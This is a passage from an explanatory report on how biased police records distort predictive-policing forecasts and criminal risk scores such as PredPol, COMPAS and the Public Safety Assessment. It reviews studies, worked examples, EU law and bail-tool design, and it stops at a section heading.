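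In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers in a flagged area would find 20% more crime there, and added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The algorithm increasingly concentrated its predictions in the flagged areas. Because they chose the 20% figure, the simulation shows a possible mechanism but does not measure its size in any real city.

The comparison between arrests and drug use also has weaknesses. A national survey may not describe Oakland well, and respondents may conceal their drug use. The comparison also counts drug users where they live, while police may catch them elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors. Outdoor drug markets may cluster in a few places, so some of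 the gap could still be real, but this clustering seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

PredPol objected that its forecasts used neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum answered that the Oakland data were crime reports, which included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police data with an independent health survey. She also argued that police records of any kind will mislead an algorithm if they cover crime more fully in some areas than in others.

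Her last argument is right in principle, but the Oakland data cannot show how large the problem is for burglary or car theft. Including drug incidents without an arrest does not help much, because officers usually have to discover those incidents too. PredPol's objection did not hold for every customer. The Markup later found that some departments used the company's software to forecast drug crimes, against its advice. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 such predictions.

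### How a feedback loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model what happens when police choose where to patrol based on the crimes they have discovered. Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and the urn starts with 50 balls for each. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol that district and return the ball. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for the same district. A patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in East and 11% in West.

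If e and w are the districts' current shares of the balls, the average number of balls added per day is

East: e × 0.10

West: w × 0.11

Sharing patrols in proportion to crime would give West 52% of them (0.11 ÷ 0.21). But the number of new balls depends on where police already patrol as well as on crime. When West has 60% of the balls, it gains an average of 0.066 a day and East gains 0.040. West therefore receives 62% of the new balls, which raises its share above 60%. West's share rises in this way at every level below 100%, so West eventually gets almost all the patrols.

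If both districts have a 10% discovery rate, the urn never corrects an unfair start. With 80 balls for East and 20 for West, East gains an average of 0.08 balls a day and West gains 0.02, so new records arrive in the same four-to-one ratio as the old ones.

The mix of balls in the urn shifts very slowly when the rates are 10% and 11%, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The shift is faster if a program discards old records. Suppose police start with equal patrols, then divide each year's patrols in proportion to only the previous year's discoveries. The ratio of West's patrols to East's grows by 10% a year. West gets 52% of patrols in the second year, which is the correct share, but 59% in the fifth, 70% in the tenth and 91% in the twenty-fifth. If West's discovery rate were 20%, it would have 94% of patrols by the fifth year.

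Ensign and colleagues correct this by ignoring some of the discoveries from the district that police patrol more. After a discovery in one district, the program adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. The average daily gains become

East: e × 0.10 × w

West: w × 0.11 × e

Both expressions contain e × w, so the urn gains 10 balls for East for every 11 for West, whatever the current shares, and West's share settles at 52%. When the urn holds 80 balls for East and 20 for West and the discovery rates are equal, each district gains 0.016 balls a day and the imbalance gradually disappears. A department can filter its records this way before they enter the software, without changing the vendor's algorithm.

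The correction works only if police sometimes patrol every district and the department knows how likely each patrol was. It adjusts for the number of patrols but not for how officers behave on them. If a patrol in North, a neighbourhood in the first section's example, detects twice the share of offences that a patrol in South does, the corrected program will still rate North as twice as criminal, because the correction stops the runaway feedback in the forecasts but doesn't remove the bias in the label.

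Ensign and colleagues found that adding victims' reports to the data weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it as long as the data also include crimes that police discover themselves. Akpinar and colleagues explain that the loop disappears in Ensign and colleagues' model if police use only victims' reports and those reports accurately reflect crime.

### When victims do not report crimes

A 2018 US survey, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, found that victims reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults to the police, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and other sexual assaults. If the share reported for a given type of crime were the same in every neighbourhood, a forecast for that crime would still rank neighbourhoods correctly. The US survey has no published rates for individual neighbourhoods, so Akpinar and colleagues used data from Bogotá, Colombia,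 where the chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 people across 19 districts.

In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%. The table applies the survey's figures for three districts to 1,000 residents of each.

| District | Victims | Share who report | Victims who report |
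|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 |
| Usme | 90 | 33% | 30 |

Usaquén had twice as many victims as Usme, but fewer of them told the police.

To see how this affects forecasts, the researchers simulated six years of crime in Bogotá that matched the survey. They trained one PredPol-style model on all the simulated crimes and another on only those that victims would have reported. Each model picked 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. Because the crimes were simulated, they knew where the real hot spots were.

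The model using complete data did well in every district, but the model using only reported crimes predicted 20% of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A moving-average model produced similar errors. Patrols did not affect crime or reporting in this simulation, so victims' reports can misdirect police even without a feedback loop.

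Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model still often put them in the wrong squares. The division raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same proportion, while the unreported crimes may be concentrated in a few squares. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would require representative surveys in hundreds of small areas.

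Victims in poor or minority neighbourhoods are not always less likely to report crime. One US study found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Other research found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate. Victims' reports could therefore overstate crime in some Black neighbourhoods and understate it in others.

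### Arrests in the Los Angeles experiment

Brantingham and colleagues tested whether PredPol's forecasts led to biased arrests, using arrest records from an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they co-founded PredPol and are directors. Each day of the experiment, an analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 boxes on a map, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had chosen the boxes. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, not arrests.

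The table combines the three divisions' figures for Black, Latino and white people, adjusted because one division had fewer days with the algorithm's map.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of those arrests | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Arrests inside the marked boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share of those arrests | 48.5% | 55.8% |
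| Latino share | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |

Across the divisions, the choice of map made almost no difference to who was arrested. Inside the boxes, there were nearly twice as many arrests when the algorithm chose the locations, but more than twice as much reported crime, so there were slightly fewer arrests per reported crime. The Black share of arrests was higher in the algorithm's boxes, but there were so few arrests that the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

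This is good evidence that replacing these analysts with PredPol did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests. It is little help in judging whether reported crime is a fair label, because the analysts also relied on police information. If both maps neglected areas where victims don't call the police, the comparison would not reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods, and that stops and searches could have increased without more arrests. They also warn that the result may not hold if a department forecasts arrests, or forecasts offences that officers have wide discretion to pursue.

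### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

The Markup published its analysis in 2021, after the news site Gizmodo found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured web server. The reporters examined more than 5.9 million predictions made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 US cities and counties. They matched the predictions to census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. In each city or county, they compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions with the whole jurisdiction.

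In at least 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher share of white residents. Low-income households were also over-represented in the most-targeted block groups in 27 places. These patterns were not very strong. The typical correlation between a block group's predictions and its population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

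PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that neighbourhoods with more patrol boxes were places where residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". That may be true, but residents can report more crime either because they suffer more of it or because a larger share of victims call the police. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not separate these explanations or show that the label was biased. It did show that any harm from extra police attention would fall mostly on poorer people and on Black and Latino residents.

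The forecasts also do not show what officers did. Nearly every department refused to say how its officers responded to them. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed responses to fewer than 2% of predictions, though those records may be incomplete. In the departments that released arrest data, the reporters found no strong link between the timing of predictions and arrests.

According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers could reduce this gap by accepting less accurate forecasts. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims. But the study measured accuracy against recorded crime, which the forecasts were also based on, so whether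 the change would leave victims less protected depends on how well those records reflect where victims are.

### How patrols change the record

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured what happened inside the boxes that PredPol marked on officers' maps in an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used for daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar ones that they would have seen afterward if the change had not been made.

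When a box appeared on officers' maps, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. The margin of error is wide, running from almost no effect to about twice that size. Crime did not seem to move to neighboring boxes, since it also fell in an area that included the eight surrounding ones.

By contrast, calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes per shift, an increase larger than the average of 0.5. Officers may have heard more shots, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker.

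The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the label. PredPol used calls about gunfire in its forecasts, so an increase in calls would bring more patrols back to the same box, while a drop in burglary and car theft would bring fewer. If a box would have had ten car thefts without patrols and officers prevent three, the next forecast will use the seven that were recorded. The program may then move patrols away from a place where they were preventing crime, because the record doesn't show how much crime would have happened without them.

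Jabri also found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the targeted boxes, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. This difference was only marginally significant in the targeted boxes but clearer when the surrounding boxes were included. Jabri found weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose.

These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing patrol boxes, while Jabri compared boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes they were not. Patrols could widen racial differences in arrests whether an analyst or an algorithm chose the location. Jabri's paper is still a draft. Because the jurisdiction did not track its police cars, the study measures the effect of putting a box on a map rather than the effect of a known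 amount of patrol. The study also had no survey of unreported crime.

### Use up to 2026

Almost sixty US cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, and the company renamed itself Geolitica the following year. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using the software. Some gave practical reasons. A police spokesman in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said his department did not need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew". Wired reported in 2023 that Geolitica would close at the end of that year and that SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, had hired its engineers.

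Interest in the method continued after PredPol's closure. In July 2026, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, described the most disciplined and transparent forms of predictive policing as a natural extension of hot spots policing, which sends officers to the small areas where crime concentrates. Its report, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, said other applications had more mixed results and urged police to confirm that the tools work.

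Crimes missing from police records still make these forecasts hard to test. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used police data from Baltimore and treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened. It then applied the same reporting probability to every neighbourhood, which left out the differences in reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá. The paper lists both choices among its limitations.

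*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes checking police records by grouping areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and flagging those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. A police force could use this to decide where to look more closely, but the paper cautions that an unusual reporting pattern does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

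## Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Most risk scores that courts, probation officers and parole boards use also predict an outcome taken from police records. A judge deciding on a sentence or release wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, usually a serious one, but the score estimates whether police will arrest the person again, or in some tools whether a court will convict them again, within a period such as two years.

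### From offence to conviction

An offence leads to a conviction only after several people have made decisions about it. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a funnel. The table lists the funnel's main steps and adds the errors that can occur at each.

| Step | What drops out | What can enter by mistake |
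|---|---|---|
| Police learn of an offence | Offences that nobody reports and no officer discovers | False or mistaken reports |
| Police record it | Complaints that officers reject, and offences that end in an informal warning | Offences that officers classify wrongly |
| Police arrest someone | Cases without a suspect, and cases that end in a fine or citation | Arrests of innocent people |
| Prosecutors bring a charge | Cases they decline to pursue | Charges that are more or less serious than the act |
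| A court convicts | Dismissals and acquittals | Wrongful convictions, including guilty pleas by innocent people |

Most offences never lead to an arrest, often because no one reports them to the police. In a 2019 national survey, US victims said they had reported about two in five violent crimes. In a set of 16 states discussed below, police made an arrest in about half of the assaults they recorded. If both figures applied to the same 100 assaults, police would hear of 40 and make arrests for 20. A person who commits one assault would have a 20% chance of arrest. Someone who commits five would have a 67% chance of at least one arrest (1 − 0.8⁵), if the chances are independent. Rearrest therefore identifies persistent offenders more reliably than occasional ones, although some research suggests that the most frequent offenders are better at avoiding arrest for any one crime.

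A developer can choose a step later than arrest as the label. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which probation services use in England and Wales, predicts a new conviction. Using convictions excludes many mistaken arrests, but it also misses real offences that prosecutors could not prove, and it depends on the choices of prosecutors, judges and juries as well as the police. Supervision also affects the record, because an officer who checks on a parolee every week will notice more than an officer who never visits. There is no rearrest or reconviction label for people whom a court keeps in jail.

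### COMPAS and the dispute over its errors

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, using their criminal records and their answers to a questionnaire but not their race. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), built the recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with the new charges they faced over the next two years. Of the people COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again, counting offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Of those it had rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% later had one on record.

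The errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rates). Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk (the false negative rates).

Northpointe and several researchers replied that this was the wrong test. They considered COMPAS fair because a given rating went with about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Later papers proved that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when rearrest rates differ between groups. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so a score calibrated in this way will tend to place more Black defendants above the cut-off, including more who are not rearrested.

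ProPublica and its critics disagreed about which errors to compare, but they all used rearrest to measure those errors. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how the error rates would change if some reoffending was missing from the records. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended, missed some white defendants who did, and arrested no innocent people. Under these assumptions, if the two groups reoffended at the same rate, 12% of white defendants would have reoffended without being arrested.

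The records cannot show how COMPAS rated these hidden reoffenders, so the paper calculates a range of possible results. The table works through one hypothetical case, in which COMPAS rated 40 of the 120 hidden reoffenders among 1,000 white defendants as higher risk and the other 80 as lower risk.

| | White defendants, by rearrest | White defendants, with hidden reoffenders added | Black defendants |
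|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders per 1,000 | 390 | 510 | 510 |
| False positive rate | 23% | 20% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 52% | 28% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend | 59% | 71% | 63% |

In this example, both of the gaps that ProPublica found widen. This happens whenever COMPAS had rated between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders as higher risk. Outside that range, one gap widens and the other narrows. The error rates are further apart than before even though the reoffending rates are now equal, which contradicts many people's reading of the dispute as showing that unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal reoffending. The example also weakens Northpointe's defence, because a white defendant rated higher risk now has a 71% chance of reoffending, compared with 63% for a Black defendant.

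Equal reoffending is an assumption, and different assumptions would give different results. The same uncertainty affects findings that seem to favour Black defendants. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool overestimated the risk of white offenders. If police there miss more reoffending by white people than by Black people, some of that overestimate may not be real.

### Predicting only violent rearrest

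Police have wide discretion over drug and traffic offences, so a common remedy is to predict only arrests for violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp made an influential case for relying on violent arrests in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016). They studied the risk tool that US federal probation officers use, in a sample of about 35,000 Black and white offenders, and found that Black and white offenders with the same score were later arrested at similar rates. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and Skeem and Lowenkamp attributed 66% of that difference to criminal history.

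The case for using violent arrests as the measure depends on evidence that police make them more evenly across racial groups. Officers have less choice about arresting a robbery suspect than about arresting someone with a little cannabis. The racial mix of offenders that victims of violence describe in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for those crimes. Several earlier studies also found that police were less likely to make an arrest when a violent offender was Black, the opposite of what heavier enforcement against Black people would produce.

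Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this case on incident data. Through a national FBI system, police forces list the crimes they know about, whether or not they arrest anyone, with details of the victim and the offender. The researchers took the records for 2007 to 2016 from the 16 states that used the system for all their crime data. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each of whom the police had recorded as Black or white. This left about 3.5 million incidents, for which they calculated

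arrest rate = incidents that led to an arrest ÷ recorded incidents.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
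| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

White offenders were arrested at a higher rate than Black offenders for every offence, though the gaps for murder and rape were small. If these gaps were the only source of error in the record, a model of violent rearrest would tend to understate the risk of Black offenders compared with white ones. Researchers expect the opposite bias from drug arrests.

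Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

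As with North and South, a model that can tell Nashville from Memphis will rate people in Nashville as about twice as risky as people in Memphis who are just as likely to commit an assault that police hear about. Differences between offences matter as much. On average across the states, police made arrests in 63% of aggravated assaults but 29% of rapes. A man likely to commit another rape could therefore score less than half as high as one equally likely to commit another aggravated assault, and a judge might release him because of his low score.

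The researchers also compared incidents with similar circumstances, such as whether a weapon was used and whether the victim knew the offender. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies and 3% to 4% higher in assaults, with no clear difference for rape or murder. These estimates changed with the mix of cases. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this link weakened or even reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore could not correct the label by multiplying offenders' risk by one fixed number for each race.

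Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find the offender. Forces may also record crimes differently. The data cannot be used to separate these explanations, and they leave out crimes that police never heard about. Other research finds that people are generally more likely to report violence when the victim is Black, which could offset some of the gap. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. The records also do not identify individuals, so they cannot be used to follow anyone from one offence to the next.

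If a court is concerned about violence, predicting violent rearrest is still probably better than predicting any arrest, because it excludes the drug and traffic arrests that depend most on where officers patrol. But the measure is not unbiased, and because violent rearrests are uncommon, developers have fewer examples for training a model.

### Estimating the crimes that police never recorded

Researchers have known for decades that arrests measure crime imperfectly. Yet in their review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that most tests for algorithmic bias effectively treat arrests as an unbiased record of offending. They describe several ways biased arrest records could bias a risk score, and report that little research has tried to measure the size of the effect.

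Zilka and colleagues made one such attempt, using arrest histories from Harris County, Texas, between 1992 and 2012. They sampled 10,000 people and calculated four risk scores for each, following the published formulas. When they compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime, Black people's scores were only slightly higher.

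Next, the researchers estimated the offences that had not led to an arrest. A national health survey asks people whether they have used or sold drugs or driven while intoxicated, and whether police have arrested them. A national crime survey asks victims about assaults, robberies, sexual offences and thefts, and what happened afterwards. From these surveys, the researchers estimated the arrest rate for each crime by age, sex and race, and then calculated

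total offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate.

For example, if a group has 100 arrests for drunk driving and 2% of its drunk-driving offences lead to arrest, it has committed 5,000 offences, 4,900 of which are missing from the record. If the arrest rate is 1%, the same 100 arrests imply 10,000 offences. The researchers assigned the missing offences at random to people in the sample, giving more to those with earlier arrests for the same crime. They then repeated the comparison, matching people on their estimated offences instead of their arrests.

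The table shows how much higher Black people scored than similar white people, as a percentage of each score's full range.

| Score | What it predicts | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | Any new arrest before trial | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | A new violent arrest before trial | 0.9 | 4.7 |
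| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | A new conviction | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | A missed court date or new arrest before trial | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap widened less for the violent-arrest score than for the any-arrest score. This fits the survey evidence that Black men were more likely than white men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving. Changing the assumptions about who committed the missing offences altered the gaps but did not remove them. The researchers found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the crime survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate separate arrest rates, so they used the rates for white people.

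The method makes some increase likely because all four formulas use a person's recorded history. If police arrest a larger share of Black offenders, a Black person who has committed as many offences as a white person will have more arrests on file and so a higher score. The study therefore mainly measures bias in the formulas' inputs. It has no data on anyone's later offending, so its result applies to rearrest as a label only if people with similar pasts go on to offend at similar rates. It also applied national arrest rates to a single county. Still, it shows that an audit comparing people with equal arrest records can miss most of a racial gap.

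### Whether fairness costs accuracy

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that some researchers confuse rearrest with reoffending when they warn that making a risk score fairer will reduce public safety. They reason that adjusted models predict rearrest less accurately, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. But if arrests exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, lowering their scores could make a model worse at predicting rearrest and better at predicting reoffending. Safety suffers only if the adjustment more than corrects for the bias in the arrests.

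This is possible in principle. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that leaving out the neighbourhood has this effect in the example of North and South. Whether it happens with COMPAS depends on the data.

The article describes a series of models trained on COMPAS data, each more strongly constrained than the last to rate Black defendants low risk as often as everyone else. The model with the most equal rates was 53% accurate for Black defendants, compared with 76% for the standard model. These figures seem to measure agreement with COMPAS's own risk category, not with rearrest. The article also compares the models' predictions with two years of rearrest records for 1,244 people. It defines a "positive" prediction as high risk in one place and low risk in another. The counts match the known racial difference in rearrest only if "positive" means low risk,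 so the table uses that definition.

| | Standard model | Most equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated low risk | 403 of 621 (65%) | 607 of 621 (98%) |
| Other defendants rated low risk | 541 of 623 (87%) | 614 of 623 (99%) |
| Rearrested defendants rated high risk | 210 of 441 (48%) | 20 of 441 (5%) |
| Correct predictions of rearrest | 923 of 1,244 (74%) | 820 of 1,244 (66%) |

The most equal model treats the groups alike by rating almost everyone as low risk, so a court could get nearly the same result without the tool.

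Even allowing for biased arrests, this model is unlikely to predict reoffending better than the standard model. Compared with that model, it moved a net 204 Black defendants from high risk to low risk, of whom 143 had a new arrest and 61 did not. This change improves predictions of reoffending only if fewer than half of the 204 reoffended. Even if none of the 61 did, at least 42 of the 143 people with a new arrest (29%) would have to be innocent of any new offence. Uneven policing mostly means that officers catch some offenders and miss others, not that they arrest innocent people. If police overlook white reoffenders, the natural correction is to raise some white defendants' scores, but this model lowered them.

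The argument is stronger if the intended outcome is violent crime, as the article says it should be, because many of the 143 arrests may have been for minor offences. But the article does not count violent arrests separately. It also says there is no empirical evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The evidence on drug use supports this claim, but for violence the claim is hard to reconcile with the victim surveys that Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues discuss.

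Another experiment in the article supports its title better. It pushed the models towards equal error rates instead of equal ratings. Correct predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested fell only from 952 to 944 of 1,244, while the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk fell from 96 to 27. The adjustment therefore made the model fairer with little loss of accuracy, even when judged by rearrest, though the adjusted model also identified far fewer of the people who had a new arrest (180, down from 290).

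### Predictions from an unequal past

Mayson (2019) argues in the law article *Bias In, Bias Out* (not Rambachan and Roth's paper of the same title) that the problem is prediction itself. Any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model of arrest will predict more arrests of Black people, whatever features the developer removes. Judges who rely on their own impressions also learn from that past, so Mayson thinks that rejecting algorithms would only lead to predictions that reflect it less precisely.

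Mayson also opposes adjusting the scores to make groups equal. Arrest rates may well misrepresent offending rates, but nobody knows the true rates, so an adjusted score would match neither the data nor any offending rate that could be verified. Where no data fairly represent serious crime, Mayson concludes that courts should not predict it at all, and should not predict "any arrest" instead. Where the data are sound, Mayson argues that officials should respond to high risk with support rather than detention where possible.

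One reply is that leaving the scores unadjusted also involves a guess. A court that reads a rearrest score as the risk of reoffending assumes that police detect the same share of offences in every group, and the evidence from drug surveys and violent incidents contradicts that. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova propose a middle course of reporting how a tool's apparent fairness would change under a range of assumptions about missed offences.

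Another reply is that a model does not always reproduce the past faithfully. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that a standard model trained on COMPAS data increased the racial imbalance in the ratings by about a fifth. Rambachan and Roth showed that selective records can make predictions favour the group that suffered discrimination. Mayson's narrower claim, that the choice of target largely determines the racial disparity in the predictions, fits both results better than the claim that every prediction reproduces the past.

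Offering support would make mistakes less harmful, since someone wrongly rated as high risk might get unneeded job training instead of being locked up. But the tool would also need a different label because, as with the hospital's care programme, the people at greatest risk are not necessarily those who would benefit most from help.

### What EU law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests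 on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. According to European Commission guidelines, it also generally does not cover forecasts of crime in particular places.

The word "solely" means that law enforcement bodies, including those that carry out sentences, may still use AI to assess the risk of offending or reoffending if the assessment does not rest on profiling alone. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, so they need human oversight, documentation and accuracy testing. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A separate 2016 directive on police data already forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees the right to human intervention.

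The ban applies whichever outcome the developer chose to predict, so a better label would not make a prohibited tool legal. The label matters more for high-risk tools, because their developers must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. They must also check for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A developer who uses rearrest to represent reoffending would have to do both.

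## Choosing the outcome for bail decisions

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home, must pay bail first or stays in jail until the case ends. No court has yet convicted the defendant of the charge, so the law allows fewer reasons for jail than at sentencing. Those reasons vary by state, and they limit which outcomes an algorithm can usefully predict.

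### What the law lets a judge consider

In New York, a judge may restrict a defendant's freedom only to make sure that the person returns to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) explain in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that judges there may not set bail because they think someone is dangerous. But the statute also lists factors that judges must consider, and some may have nothing to do with returning to court. Since 2022, the list has included any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm.

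Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider the risk of a new crime as well as the risk of a missed court date, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A model that predicts only missed court dates would therefore omit one of the risks an Iowa judge must consider. New York judges may not act on the risk of rearrest, so they could not use a prediction of it, however accurate.

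New York City's own tool follows the state's ban on considering future crime. The ban shaped the goals of a group, including the behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2021), that rebuilt the tool between 2017 and 2019. The new version scores defendants from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend every court date.

The rule has a drawback. The Data Collaborative for Justice judged New York's bail reform a success overall but found more reoffending in a high-risk subgroup, according to Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025). A rearrest score might identify those people, but the researchers noted that this finding "collides with the statute's non-risk-based structure".

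### Three outcomes on separate scales

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to their judges, uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to predict three outcomes, and reports each one separately. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, describe the tool in *Triage Score*.

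| Outcome | What counts | PSA output | Main weakness as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | The court issues a warrant because the defendant missed a required date | Score from 1 to 6 | Treats fleeing and forgetting alike |
| New criminal activity | An arrest or citation for any offence that can carry a jail term | Score from 1 to 6 | Depends on policing, and counts minor offences like serious ones |
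| New violent criminal activity | The same, for violent offences only | Flag, yes or no | Rare, so developers have few examples |

The PSA adds up published points for each outcome, and the same fact can count much more toward one outcome than another. Missing two court dates in the past two years adds 4 of a possible 7 points for failure to appear, but only 2 of a possible 13 for a new arrest. Being under 23 adds 2 points for a new arrest and none for failure to appear.

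Suppose Ann is 35 and faces a shoplifting charge. She has one earlier conviction, also for shoplifting, and missed two court dates last year. Ben is 19 and faces an assault charge while another case is pending. He has one earlier conviction for a minor assault and has never missed a court date.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 5 | 3 |
| New criminal activity | 3 | 5 |
| Violence flag | No | Yes |

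Ann is the greater risk if the legal test is only whether a defendant will return to court, but Ben is if the test is danger. If the developers had trained one model to predict "any misconduct", it would have combined the two risks into a single number, with the mix depending on how common each outcome was in the data.

Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA combines its three scores with its own formula, called a Decision Making Framework, to produce a recommendation for the judge. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the formula also reflects local resources and how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate. Because this formula sets the weight given to violence, people can read and dispute that weight more easily than if a developer had built it into the label.

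### An algorithm compared with New York's judges

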